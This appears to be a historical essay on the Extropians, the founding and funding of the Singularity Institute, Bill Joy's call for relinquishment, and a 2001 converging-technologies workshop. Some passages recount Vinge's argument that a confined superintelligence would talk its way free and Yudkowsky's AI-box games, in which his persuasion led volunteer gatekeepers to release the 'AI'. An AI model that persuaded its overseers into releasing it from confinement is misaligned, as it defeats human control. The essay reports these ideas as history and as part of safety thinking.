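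Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute four years later, was bolder. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the list that November. He said it explained why there was no point in discussing life after the Singularity, and offered an interim meaning of life, "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Ten days later, in *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) condensed the argument in a letter to somebody who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine, writing that "human history ends in less than thirty years".

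Yudkowsky assumed that computers double in power every eighteen months. Once they were as good as human researchers, he argued, they would do the research themselves, and each doubling would take eighteen months of their own thinking time. The first doubling would take eighteen calendar months, the next nine, the next four and a half, and the whole infinite series would add up to three years. He put the brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second and the computers of the time at 10¹². Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings, or 25 years, and adding the last three years gives a date close to his "approximately 2025". He called the arguments "actually totally implausible" because they were too optimistic in one way and too pessimistic in another.

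Four days after the letter, Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, warned the list about naive extrapolation and pointed out that Moore's law had originally specified a doubling every twelve months, not eighteen. Small changes in the doubling time shift the predicted date a lot. If each doubling took three years, Yudkowsky's method would give a date around 2052. The host of Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More*, who met More through the list in the late 1990s, also remembers finding that era's timelines unrealistic, but has become more hopeful because of recent progress in AI.

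### One person's expected years of life

Suppose that a 35-year-old in the year 2000 would ordinarily die at 80, in 2045. All the following numbers are invented.

- There is a 50 per cent chance that better medicine arrives in time to add 20 years, so that this person dies in 2065 instead.
- There is a 20 per cent chance that human engineers build repair machines, in 2060. Anyone alive when repair machines arrive lives for another 1,000 years.
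- There is a 20 per cent chance that someone builds a superintelligence, in 2030. Half the time it is helpful and makes repair machines that year. The other half of the time it kills everyone.

The last column of the table moves the engineers' machines to 2070 and the superintelligence to 2050, and leaves everything else alone.

| What might arrive | Expected further years, early dates | Expected further years, late dates |
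|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 45 | 45 |
| Medicine | 55 | 55 |
| Engineers' repair machines | 45 | 45 |
| Medicine and engineers' repair machines | 155 | 55 |
| Superintelligence | 142 | 45 |
| All three | 230 | 104 |

Engineers' repair machines alone do not help this person, because they arrive fifteen years too late. Medicine alone adds ten years. The machines and medicine together add about 110 years, because medicine may keep the person alive until the machines arrive in 2060. The superintelligence brings that arrival forward to 2030, when the person is only 65.

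With the later dates, most of the benefit disappears, because the person dies before the engineers finish, whether or not the medicine works. A superintelligence in 2050 matters to the person only if medicine has kept them alive past 80. The argument therefore depends heavily on a few dates that nobody knew, and not only on how powerful the technologies would be.

The table also assumes that success in medicine makes success in engineering neither more nor less likely, so both succeed 10 per cent of the time. If the machines could arrive only where medicine had also succeeded, both would succeed 20 per cent of the time, and the figure of 155 years would rise to 254. If the two never succeeded together, perhaps because they competed for the same scientists, the figure would fall to 55.

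The average of 230 years comes mostly from a small chance of living a thousand years, so this person shouldn't expect to live to 230. With all three technologies and the early dates, the person has an 18 per cent chance of the very long life, a 40 per cent chance of dying at 80, a 32 per cent chance of dying at 100 and a 10 per cent chance of being killed at 65.

Cryonics fits into the argument because it makes the dates less important. For someone with no other hope, a 5 per cent chance of being revived for 1,000 years would add 50 years to their life expectancy, and it wouldn't matter much whether the revival came in 2070 or 2170.

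Members did sums like this themselves. In July 1999, in a thread that began as "longevity vs singularity", one of them estimated their chance of being among the first six people to upload at one in a billion, or 1 per cent on extremely optimistic assumptions. The same member thought even an extreme pessimist should give benevolent AIs a 10 per cent chance, and concluded that it was ten times better to concentrate on AI. Paul Hughes (not the sociologist James Hughes) accepted the numbers for uploading, but asked why AIs were likely to be benevolent. He was right to ask, because the factor of ten depends on that estimate. If the chance of benevolence were one in a thousand, the same method would make uploading ten times better.

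In another reply in the thread, a participant objected that nanotechnology left some room for error while AI left little or none, so people should turn to AI only after everything else had failed. In a later message, someone complained that an opponent expected nanotechnology around 2015, and almost everything Drexler had described within a year of the first assembler, but had also assumed a 25-year gap.

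People who believed calculations like these should have been unusually careful to stay alive. *Why don't futurists try harder to stay alive?*, a later post on the blog Overcoming Bias, asks why they weren't. Some had made cryonics arrangements, including the economist Robin Hanson, who also worked on a DARPA project in the early 2000s. Many others only planned to, or thought they should. They may not have quite believed the argument, or they may have believed it and still not acted, just as many people who are sure that exercise prolongs life don't exercise.

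### Whether a superintelligence would help

In July 1999 Clark told the list, in *The race between Nanotechnology and AI*, that nobody could know which technology would come first and start the Singularity, and that "either would do". A reply under the same title accepted that a job that was hard for humans would be trivial for an AI, but added that the AI "probably has absolutely no interest in doing our housework". The joint argument is weakest here, because a superintelligence that could invent a cure for ageing would do so only if it wanted to or somebody made it.

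Vinge had been worried about this from the start. Drexler proposed confining such machines or binding them with rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought confinement would fail. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. He also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, so competitors would build more dangerous ones. He thought human extinction was a possible outcome, and not necessarily the worst one.

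Yudkowsky became less sure that the Singularity would benefit humans, but he still wanted it. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled that he had once been sure superintelligences would be ethical and would therefore upgrade him. He still thought they would be ethical, but no longer felt sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". He argued for the Singularity anyway because every earlier generation had died, and humanity might give meaning to its ancestors by giving birth to something greater. He said his dedication was "fairly unaffected" by whether the probabilities he was discussing were 0 or 90 per cent.

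By 1998, Yudkowsky no longer saw superintelligence mainly as a way to live longer. Our 35-year-old would care a great deal about a chance of being killed in 2030, but in Yudkowsky's view that chance hardly affected what one ought to do. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to speed up the development of self-improving AI. The institute turned to safety only after he became worried about the risks.

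### Other reasons for the same three hopes

The members' own explanation is that the technologies depend on one another. This fits Vinge, Bostrom and Yudkowsky well, since each described how one development would cause the next, but it fits Max More much less well. It also doesn't explain why the list settled on these technologies in particular, because most technologies help some others. Nobody founded a movement around batteries and robots, for example, though better batteries would help robots and better robots could build batteries.

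Members agreed on the three technologies but disagreed about the order in which they would arrive. In April 1998 one of them voted for nanotechnology first and uploading second, unless a superintelligence suddenly emerged from the internet and completed both at what would seem to us the same time. I don't think this disagreement shows whether their enthusiasm came before their reasons, because the order wouldn't matter much if each technology really would produce the others.

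Cryonics better explains how the first connections formed. Max More was a cryonicist before he became an Extropian. In 1985, Alcor's magazine *Cryonics* reprinted Drexler's Lake Tahoe talk on cell repair, months before *Engines of Creation* came out. Cryonicists had an unusually strong reason to read about molecular machines, because reviving frozen patients would require repairing their cells.

This explanation accounts less well for the interest in superintelligence, or for how later members arrived. Yudkowsky says he grew up with a copy of *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, the journalist Ed Regis's book about people like the Extropians, and found Vinge's idea in a library book. Cryonics was not a condition of belonging, either. The Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* says that people who agreed on extending life could disagree about what causes ageing and whether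 cryonics was a worthwhile backup.

Perhaps programmers found all this easy to believe because they were used to treating things as code. You can see hints of this in the Extropians' writing. Max More hoped that posthumans would be "self-programming". Yudkowsky wrote about the brain as a machine in which you could speed up the neurons, add more and rearrange them as you liked. His 1998 essay ends with "the greatest hacker of them all" compiling a last line of code. A person who thinks of minds, bodies and materials as information will expect progress in computing to carry over to all of them.

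A metaphor is weak evidence of why someone believes something, because programmers use programming metaphors for whatever they believe. Thinking in those metaphors can't have been enough to make people Extropians, since most programmers in the 1990s had no interest in being frozen. It may have made people overconfident about biology, where there was nothing like Moore's law to extrapolate.

Libertarian politics had a bigger place in the movement's documents. More's fifth principle, "Spontaneous Order", favoured markets over central planning, and he denounced the use of state power to decide which self-experiments were safe or effective. Someone with these views has an obvious reason to like technologies that individuals can buy or build without permission. Hughes adds that the Singularity suited libertarians because, like the Second Coming, it required no collective action.

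But members of the World Transhumanist Association wanted much the same technologies, and most of them were not libertarians, so people could evidently come to these hopes without the politics. The hopes and the politics were also in some tension, because More wrote that no group of experts could ever understand and control an economy, while many of his readers were looking forward to a single mind that perhaps could.

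The list's politics do more to explain its interest in money. Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo all took part in the list, and all worked on digital cash that would not need a central bank. Bostrom also thanked Finney, among others, for comments on his superintelligence paper. A former list administrator argues in *The Future Is Extropian* (2025) that Bitcoin, general AI and prediction markets were not independent inventions but grew from shared assumptions about autonomy and coordination. It is easier to show that the same people were involved than that the ideas had a common origin, since someone can be interested in both cryptography and AI without getting either interest from the other.

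### A secular religion?

Hughes called the Singularity "a vision of techno-Rapture for secular, alienated, relatively powerless, techno-enthusiasts". The three technologies closely match religious hopes. Life extension offers eternal life, molecular machines offer the resurrection of the frozen, and a superintelligence is something like a god. The parallel explains why the group found the combination so moving, which the argument from dependence doesn't. It also explains some of their prose, such as the 1998 essay in which Yudkowsky looks forward to a "Final Dawn" and to humanity waking from its dream.

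More would have rejected the comparison. In his principles, he condemns faith, dogma and the "illusory heaven" of religion, and insists that progress depends on people's own efforts. But not every member minded religious language. When *Wired* magazine described the Extropians in 1999 as "techno-believers with boundless faith" in science, Owen (1999) told the list in *Re* that he found the passage unobjectionable.

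The comparison to religion explains less about how members reasoned. Vinge said what he would expect to see if he were wrong. Bostrom added postscripts to his paper for ten years, and in the last one said that superintelligence by 2033 was less likely than not. People can defend a faith this way, but this is more common with forecasts. None of the poll results Hughes reports measured whether members were alienated or powerless. A religious need could explain why people wanted the argument to be true, but it would not affect whether it was true.

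### Why space colonies faded

The Extropians inherited a fourth hope, expansion into space, from the L5 Society, but they did much less with it, and it became one of their many interests. The first issue of *Extropy* included space exploration, and in 1996 More still promised that migration into space would "immensely enlarge" the energy and resources available to us. His reading list also included a book by Jerry Pournelle.

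The religious explanation doesn't account for this, since space would suit a secular religion very well. Shared membership doesn't explain it either, because several of the same people had been in both movements. Politics explains it a little. A colony like O'Neill's would in practice have needed government money, whereas people could pay for their own freezing. Programmers may also have noticed that rocket power, unlike computing power, wasn't doubling every eighteen months.

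Longer life, molecular machines and superintelligence would each make living in space easier, but none of them required anyone to live there. This dependence best explains why the Extropians concentrated on these three technologies rather than on space settlement. Vinge wrote that science fiction writers could once set their galactic empires safely in the far future. By 1993 he thought that, "sadly", even an empire of a few planets would come only after the Singularity, a period nobody could foresee. Yudkowsky said he had given up a childhood plan to build his own planet. Bostrom still expected civilisations to spread across the galaxy, but by sending out self-copying machines, which would be much easier to build once nanotechnology arrived. On this view, someone in 1999 who badly wanted to live in space would have done better to leave rocketry and work on AI.

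## 2000 to 2004: dot-com money and the founding of the Singularity Institute

In September 1999, the month he turned twenty, Eliezer Yudkowsky posted *History of ExI and Foresight?* to the Extropians' mailing list. He asked how the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute had started, how big their first groups were, where they had found their early funders and what their charters said. He told readers they could guess why he was asking, but not to take it as a promise.

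Within months, Yudkowsky had finished *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), which set out the technologies, money and actions he thought it would take to reach the Singularity and proposed a new institution to pursue it. He was evidently worried that nanotechnology might come first. In the contents list he posted as *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, the part on what to do in that case is 28 kilobytes long, compared with 5 for the part on starting an institute.

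### Where the money came from

The money came from Brian Atkins, another member of the list. In June 2000 he argued there about whether a good Extropian could choose to live on very little, and his opponent asked what he himself was doing for the cause. Atkins (2000), in *Re: Are you an extropian?*, answered that he had given $10,000 each to the Extropy Institute and Foresight, and that he was "now supporting Eliezer's AI/Singularity research indefinitely". He was about to turn 26 and marry Sabine Stoeckel, a German Extropian he had met on the list in December 1998.

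Atkins had founded HyperMart, which gave small businesses free websites, and sold it in 1998 to Go2Net, a company that ran a group of popular sites. InternetNews' *go2net Acquires Hypermart Business Hosting Service* (1998) reported that HyperMart had over 60,000 member businesses and was adding about 400 a day. The companies did not disclose the price, but they accounted for the deal as a "pooling of interests", which American rules then allowed only when the buyer paid almost entirely in its own shares. So Atkins probably received Go2Net stock rather than cash, and how rich he became would have depended on when he sold it.

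In July 2000 another internet company, InfoSpace, agreed to buy Go2Net for shares worth $4 billion. By early August, according to The Seattle Times' *BIG FISH IN A WEB POND* (2000), a fall in InfoSpace's share price had cut the deal's value to about $2.5 billion. Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel (soon Sabine Atkins) and Yudkowsky incorporated the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Georgia on 27 July, near the top of the market. Atkins may have sold his Go2Net shares long before, but he told the list that he held many other public and private investments and hoped to give more as they grew.

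Nobody seems to have published the total Atkins gave. *Transparency and Financials*, from the institute's successor, MIRI, lists everyone who has given at least $500,000 since 2000, except for a few anonymous cryptocurrency investors. Atkins is not on the list, so he probably gave less than that.

This was shared money in the sense of section one, but it doesn't show much about what the internet industry thought of superintelligence. Atkins already believed in the cause and spent his own fortune on it, and there is no evidence that anyone at Go2Net knew or cared. The Foresight Institute had similar donors. In 2000 its senior associates, who pledged a yearly donation, included Luke Nosek, a founder of the company that became PayPal, and John Gilmore, an early employee of Sun Microsystems. Both also contributed links about venture capital and Ray Kurzweil to the institute's news site, Nanodot.

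### What the founders meant to build

In September 2000 someone on the Extropians' list asked whether the new institute's business was to pursue machine intelligence or to "exercise a belief system". "Neither," Yudkowsky replied, in a message that Atkins quoted. "We're here to build the superintelligence." He added that the founders had refined their analysis until they knew this course was significantly more promising than any other.

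The founders planned to start with what Yudkowsky called a *seed AI*, a program designed to understand and rewrite itself. Programmers would write a first version just clever enough to find ways to improve its own code, and the founders expected this to set off the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good had described. Yudkowsky's "Coding a Transhuman AI", first published in 1998, explained how such a program might work. He rushed out a second version in May 2000 for a Foresight gathering.

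Whether a program could keep improving itself without limit depends on how much each improvement helps it find the next one. If a program makes itself 10 per cent better, and later rounds add only 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on, the gains will never total more than 20 per cent. If each round yields at least as much as the one before, there is no such ceiling. Nobody in 2000 had a self-improving program on which to measure this, so Yudkowsky's confidence rested on argument.

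The founding simplified Yudkowsky's plan. He had thought he would need to start an AI industry first, and had meant to develop the software in the open. By September 2000 he had marked large parts of *The Plan to Singularity* as obsolete, because he now thought a small team might build the seed AI directly.

Ordinary programs are hard for other programs to read and alter, which was a practical obstacle to building the seed AI. The institute therefore started work on Flare, a new programming language that would store code in a form software could easily inspect and annotate. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the project's launch to July 2001, under a programmer named Dmitriy Myshkin, and its cancellation to 2003. Work on the seed AI never reached the point where it needed Flare.

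From April 2001, the institute could accept tax-deductible gifts. Yudkowsky (2001) told the Extropians in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, "And the world moves just a little closer to the horizon." The Foresight Institute's news site carried a longer version of the announcement, which gave the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" and said the institute was beginning to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects.

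### Why Yudkowsky stopped expecting a kind machine

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky argued for building a superintelligence without worrying much about its values. If there are facts about what is right, he reasoned, a superintelligence will discover them, as it will discover facts about physics, and act on them. If there are no such facts, then nothing matters and nothing can be lost. Only the first possibility should therefore affect the decision, and it favours going ahead as fast as possible.

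The argument leaves out a third case, in which no moral fact would motivate every possible mind, but people still care about their lives, their children and much else, and can lose all of it. Someone who gave this case even a 10 per cent chance would have good reason to build some kindness into the machine deliberately. The work would be wasted if the machine was going to find the moral truth anyway, but the effort would be small compared with what it might save.

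Yudkowsky later said he started in roughly this way, planning for the third case while still expecting the first. The result was "Creating Friendly AI", which he released in draft in April 2001 and in full that June. Much of it warns against assuming that an AI would be selfish or vengeful the way people are. Evolution gave humans those drives, and a program would not have them unless someone put them in or some other goal led to them.

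The design in the paper has one top goal, which Yudkowsky called Friendliness. The AI would value everything else, including its own survival and improvement, only as a means to that goal. It would also treat what its programmers told it about Friendliness as evidence of what they meant, much as a student treats a textbook that may contain misprints. An AI built this way should welcome corrections, because it would want to know about mistakes in its goals. But the programmers must get at least this part of the design right at the outset, because an AI that misunderstands what counts as a correction will have no reason to want that mistake fixed.

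Timelines places the larger change, which Yudkowsky later called his "naturalistic awakening", sometime between 2000 and 2003. He came to think of an AI as a process that steers the world towards whatever outcomes its design ranks highest. A better chess program looks further ahead for ways to win, but it never starts to question the goal of winning, because no part of the program evaluates whether that goal is worthwhile. Similarly, a superintelligence designed only to prove theorems might understand human morality perfectly well and still take people apart to make more computers.

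A philosopher who believes in moral facts can accept this, because a machine might know those facts without being built to act on them. To defend Yudkowsky's old view, one would have to show that moral knowledge would motivate any sufficiently intelligent mind, however it was designed. He had assumed this, but no longer saw why it should be true.

It also changed the case for hurrying. Around 2000 about 150,000 people died each day, so if a friendly superintelligence could have prevented all of those deaths, each day of delay meant 150,000 more. But with about six billion people alive, cutting the chance that the machine would kill everyone by one percentage point would have saved 60 million lives on average, as many as died in 400 days. So someone who cared only about saving the living, and who thought a year of extra work would reduce the risk by that much, should have waited the year.

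MIRI, as the institute is now called, says in its short history that it shifted its focus from speed to safety between 2000 and 2003. Its stated purpose on its tax form for 2000 was already "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". This is consistent with MIRI's account, because organisations fill in the form after the year has ended, and by then Yudkowsky was probably at work on "Creating Friendly AI".

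In 2002 Yudkowsky also tested Vernor Vinge's claim that nobody could keep a superintelligence confined. He played an AI that could communicate only by text, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who decided whether to let it out. He ran the test twice that year with different volunteers, and both let him out. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge how he did it, and two volunteers from his own circle are a tiny sample. Still, both volunteers knew that the aim of the game was to keep the AI confined, and a human got them to release it.

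In May 2004 the institute still planned to build the world's first artificial general intelligence. Its new executive director, Tyler Emerson, called this software project the "centerpiece" of its work in a first bulletin to supporters, *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson 2004). He wrote that the theory of how the AI would think was close to completion, but the theory of how to make it Friendly was not. The institute's policy was to wait for proof that a project this dangerous would turn out well for all of humanity, a standard so high that an institute that kept to it might never have started. But in the bulletin's frequently asked questions, the institute also recommended accelerating AI in order to accelerate the Singularity.

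That same month Yudkowsky finished a paper on what a Friendly AI should want, later titled "Coherent Extrapolated Volition". He proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and act where those wishes agreed, rather than have programmers write down the right values. In the bulletin he used Gandhi as an example of a moral hero whom most people recognise as better than themselves, rather than as someone with strangely different goals. He hoped that a machine that shared our starting point might improve in the same direction and go further.

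### How little money there was

Brandon Reinhart, a future donor, reviewed the institute's tax filings from 2002 onwards in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). From 2002 to 2004, all its grants went to Yudkowsky for work on AI. According to the forms, no "public funds" paid for these grants, since he was also an officer. Atkins or another insider may have covered them, though Reinhart doesn't say who did. The institute had about $32,450 in hand at the end of 2004.

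By 2004, the institute was asking supporters to help pay Yudkowsky. Emerson's bulletin announced a drive to raise $10,000 in donations and match it with another $10,000 from larger donors, for "a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky". One donor had pledged $2,000 so far. If Atkins was still contributing, his money presumably no longer covered all of the institute's expenses.

The bulletin also lists every donor for March and April. Edwin Evans gave $7,000, another donor gave $1,200, and two more gave $200 each. Five people gave a combined $280 a month, three of them $10 each. The total for the two months was about $9,000, more than three quarters of it from Evans. Without his gift, the institute would have raised about $13,000 a year at that rate, which would not have paid one programmer.

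Even a small list of donors could be worth having, as Evans's later giving shows. MIRI now names him among the people who have given at least half a million dollars.

The institute was short of staff as well as money. In an April 2003 update to supporters, Yudkowsky said that it needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", whom he hoped to attract by writing a book about rationality. A year later the institute had a director, but the team that was to build the superintelligence had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, and Peter Thiel began donating the following winter.

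### Companies from the same circle

Other members pursued the same technologies through business. Aaron Davidson and David Gobel started Vastmind after discussions on the Extropians' list and on Yudkowsky's list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity. The company let people sell or donate their computers' idle time to anyone who needed to run a large calculation. Gobel later co-founded the Methuselah Foundation.

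Jim Von Ehr, a software entrepreneur in Texas, had founded Zyvex in 1997 to develop Drexler's molecular manufacturing. He hired Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and Foresight adviser who had designed molecular machine parts on paper. Zyvex's early products were tools for handling objects under electron microscopes. They were far less advanced than the assembler Drexler had proposed, but laboratories would buy them, and a company needed customers or a patient owner to survive until it could build an assembler.

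Peter Voss's company Adaptive A.I., or a2i2, worked on general AI. Its staff included Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. The pseudonymous former list administrator who wrote *The Future Is Extropian* recalls working there with Voss and Legg from 2001 to 2003, and being a director of the Extropy Institute for most of that time. This is only one person's account, and it shows only that some of the same people were involved. Legg could have taken the job without holding Extropian views, since very few companies were hiring people to build general AI.

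### Bill Joy's case for giving up the research

Three months before Atkins and Yudkowsky founded their institute, Bill Joy published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, which sponsored Foresight's conferences, and he had spoken at the first one in 1989. He accepted much of what the Extropians predicted, and concluded that people should stop some of the research.

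For years Joy had been reassured by physicists' arguments that molecular machines would not work any time soon, and by his own expectation that computer chips would stop improving around 2010, when they reached physical limits. Then he learned of progress in molecular electronics, circuits whose parts are single molecules, and concluded that chips could keep improving for thirty years. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, thirty years is twenty doublings, or about a millionfold increase. Joy thought a machine that powerful might be able to run a mind as intelligent as ours.

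Joy's three technologies were genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. He feared that all three might produce things that copy themselves. An engineered germ or a molecular machine that escapes can multiply, while a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and enormous factories, which governments could watch. The new weapons might require little more than knowledge, so a small group or even one person could cause a catastrophe. Joy proposed "relinquishment", in which societies would agree not to pursue certain kinds of knowledge and would check on one another, as they do under arms treaties.

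Merkle gave the most direct reply from the Foresight Institute's side, in an interview that the institute publicised that summer. He argued that if 99.99 per cent of people obeyed a ban, the remaining 0.01 per cent would develop the technology instead. He said a ban that was not completely effective was "not effective at all", because it would stop only the responsible developers.

Joy's own argument strengthens this reply, because the easier it is for a few people to build something terrible, the harder it is to enforce a ban on building it. But Joy could answer that a lone fanatic might be able to run an assembler and still have no hope of designing one. If the research needs large laboratories for decades, stopping those laboratories may stop nearly all of it, and most of the 0.01 per cent would never get a design to use. Merkle also counted a ban that delayed the technology by thirty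 years as a failure, though thirty years might be long enough to prepare defences.

Others in these circles took the danger seriously but not the remedy. In a piece that Nanodot's editors excerpted around the start of 2001, Marvin Minsky agreed that robots might soon drive us extinct, and encouraged AI researchers to join Foresight's work. Ray Kurzweil, whose 1998 conversation with Joy had started Joy worrying, told Foresight's conference in late 2000 that people would merge with their machines. A graduate student in the audience called this "the most hideous message that has been proposed in human history". According to a *Wired News* report relayed by the Foresight Institute, there were widespread giggles, and most of the audience seemed unalarmed.

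The Singularity Institute's plan to build a Friendly AI fits Merkle's reasoning well. If somebody was going to build a superintelligence anyway, it should be people who had thought about its goals. This works only if those people are ahead, and in 2004 the institute had two members and was raising money for one salary. MIRI now wants everyone to stop developing AI until somebody has worked out how to make a superintelligence safe, which is much closer to Joy's position than to Merkle's.

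## 1995 to 2003: how defence agencies and transhumanists came to share meetings and ideas

In November 1995 Admiral David Jeremiah spoke at the Foresight Institute's fourth conference on molecular nanotechnology. He had retired as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest post in the American armed forces. According to Stanford's *Nano-tech*, he told the audience that military uses of molecular manufacturing had "even greater potential than nuclear weapons" to change the balance of power.

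The Foresight Institute's call for papers, *1995 Nanotechnology Conference* (1995), promised three days in Palo Alto with chemists, materials scientists, physicists, engineers and computer scientists, so an admiral must have stood out. He worried that an "uninformed policy maker" would restrict the work, which would hold back useful products while people who ignored the restrictions gained a permanent lead. Ralph Merkle made much the same argument against Bill Joy five years later.

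Defence writers kept repeating the speech. Petersen and Egan quoted it in *Small Security*, published in a National Defense University series in about 2002, but their version changes the complaint by having "the uniformed policymaker" impose the restrictions. Margaret Kosal, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, still had the nuclear comparison on a slide in 2010. An undated article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, called Foresight "a careful observer" of nanotechnology.

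Jeremiah's visit was a shared meeting, so by the reasoning in section one it should barely change our estimate of whether Foresight and the Pentagon were working together. He had retired and could not make commitments on anyone's behalf. What he said is better evidence, because it shows that someone recently near the top of the armed forces took Drexler's machines seriously. But the passages people quote are not about ageing, cryonics or superintelligence.

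Mark Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, gave a reason why molecular manufacturing should matter more than nuclear weapons in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper for a Foresight conference. He had read Pentagon forecasts of new rivals to the United States between 2005 and 2025, and thought they overlooked assemblers and "artificial general intelligence", a phrase that hardly anyone used at the time. Nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate, but he did not expect self-copying factories to do the same.

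If industry grew by 10 per cent a year, a country that started ten weeks before a rival would lead by about 2 per cent. If factories instead doubled in number every week, it would have 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as many as its rival, and would keep that advantage for as long as both went on doubling. A country that expected to start second would have a strong reason to attack before the gap opened. These numbers are invented, and real factories would run short of energy or materials, but the example illustrates why somebody who believed *Engines of Creation* might expect a less stable arms race than the nuclear one.

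Gubrud was an academic using published Pentagon documents, so his paper shows ideas passing from the military to a Foresight audience without military participation. The armed forces also held their own discussions of the distant future, such as a two-day meeting of "warfighters and scientists" on far-future warfare in June 2000. The cover of the meeting's summary, the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Out Of The Box And Into The Future*, lists twelve organisations, including DARPA, the army and IBM, none of which was a transhumanist group.

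### The converging-technologies workshop

On 3 and 4 December 2001, less than three months after the September 11 attacks, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Commerce held a workshop on improving human performance. It focused on "converging technologies", the combination of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, which the organisers shortened to NBIC. The results appeared the following June in *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (Roco and Bainbridge, 2002), which lists 81 participants and contributors. Of these, 31 came from government agencies and national laboratories, 30 from universities, and 20 from companies and other private bodies. Nobody gave an affiliation with any of the six nonprofits in section one.

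Five people had started planning the workshop that spring. Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge worked at the NSF, which funds much of America's university research. James Canton was president of the Institute for Global Futures in San Francisco, and Stanley Williams directed quantum science research at Hewlett-Packard. Gerold Yonas was principal scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, which helps design nuclear weapons.

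In a 1976 book, the sociologist Bainbridge had argued that German rocket enthusiasts took a "military detour", and his report with Roco cites that book. He and a colleague proposed a science of "memetics", which would study how beliefs spread and change much as geneticists study genes, partly to help governments deal with hostile movements. The report identifies Bainbridge only by his job. Although people sometimes count him as a transhumanist, we would need to know what part he played in a transhumanist group at the time before counting him as someone the two groups shared.

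Roco and Bainbridge began their argument for joining the four fields by pointing out that a neuron, a computer chip and a new alloy all get their properties from the way atoms combine into structures a few billionths of a metre across. Better tools for seeing and shaping matter at that scale, they argued, should help biologists, chip makers and materials scientists at once. Brain research would show what people needed from the new devices, and computers would handle the data.

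Like the Extropians, Roco and Bainbridge expected progress in one field to speed up the others, and they wrote that progress could become "self-catalyzing". In their account, human researchers do the work throughout and the gains come from many separate projects, so the argument doesn't depend on a superintelligence or a self-copying assembler.

The editors listed twenty benefits they thought possible within 10 to 20 years. The first was a fast, direct link between brains and machines, which would transform factories, control cars, "ensure military superiority" and make new sports possible. Others included bodies easier to repair and more resistant to ageing, profitable mining of the Moon and asteroids, and less food spoilage.

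Phillip Bond, the under secretary of commerce for technology, told the workshop that he usually tried to separate hype from hope, but had begun to doubt that this mattered in Washington, because "hype and hope end up fueling the social passion that forms our politics". He said that this passion "gets budgets passed". Newt Gingrich, the former Speaker of the House, also urged the scientists to be "unreasonable" in their planning. We should therefore read the boldest passages partly as requests for money, which makes them weaker evidence of what officials expected.

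### What the national-security panel wanted

All eight members of the national-security panel came from the armed forces' own institutions or from Sandia, counting one who had retired from the Naval Research Laboratory. They set seven goals:

- sensors and networks that would give warning of threats
- combat vehicles without crews
- better teaching for soldiers
- detection of chemical, biological, radiological and explosive attacks, and protection against them
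- lighter and better-connected equipment
- ways to improve soldiers' performance without drugs
- machines controlled directly by the brain

Only the last two would work directly on a soldier's body or brain. Crewless vehicles would remove the soldier altogether. The panel pointed out that an aircraft with no pilot would not need oxygen or an ejection seat, and could turn harder because nobody inside would suffer from the acceleration. The panel evidently thought it would often be easier to replace the pilot than to make the pilot tougher, as a transhumanist might have hoped to do.

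The members claimed that reaching their goals would make war less likely by giving the United States an overwhelming technological advantage. This is plausible if rivals conclude that they cannot win and stop trying. Gubrud's argument implies that war could become more likely, because a rival that sees the advantage coming may prefer to fight early.

Some contributors were much more cautious. Tony Fainberg, of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, considered whether airports might spot attackers by remotely detecting a racing heart, adrenaline on the skin or brain waves. He was "somewhat skeptical" of all these ideas and wanted experiments to measure false alarms. He also wrote that good equipment for finding explosives in baggage had existed since 1994 but covered only about 10 per cent of the civil aviation system.

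### Life extension and uploading in the report

Patricia Connolly, a bioengineer at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow, wrote the chapter on life extension and called her estimates a "very personal view". An artificial heart might keep someone waiting for a transplant alive for two or three years. Stem cells might add 10 to 20 years of life, as might implants or replacement cells for people with degenerative brain disease. Better-targeted treatments might cut cancer deaths by up to 30 per cent. Cancer then caused about 12 per cent of deaths worldwide, so this would postpone at most one death in 28.

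Connolly also raised a practical objection to machines like Drexler's. Engineers had proposed tiny devices that would patrol the blood vessels and repair tissue, but few had asked in detail whether blood would clot around them or the immune system would attack them. Patients with artificial heart valves already had to take anti-clotting drugs, and the salt water in the body destroys most electronics. She thought such problems might be major obstacles for the next 10 to 30 years. A defender of Drexler could reply that engineers able to place every atom could design a surface that blood would not react to, but in 2001 nobody could build one to test this.

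For poor countries, Connolly gave more attention in her chapter to clean water, malnutrition and parasites than to implants. She and the transhumanists both used the words "life extension", but she hoped for a decade or two more, while most members of the World Transhumanist Association liked the idea of living for hundreds of years. Their goals overlapped only partly, so a government that wanted her programme might not have wanted theirs.

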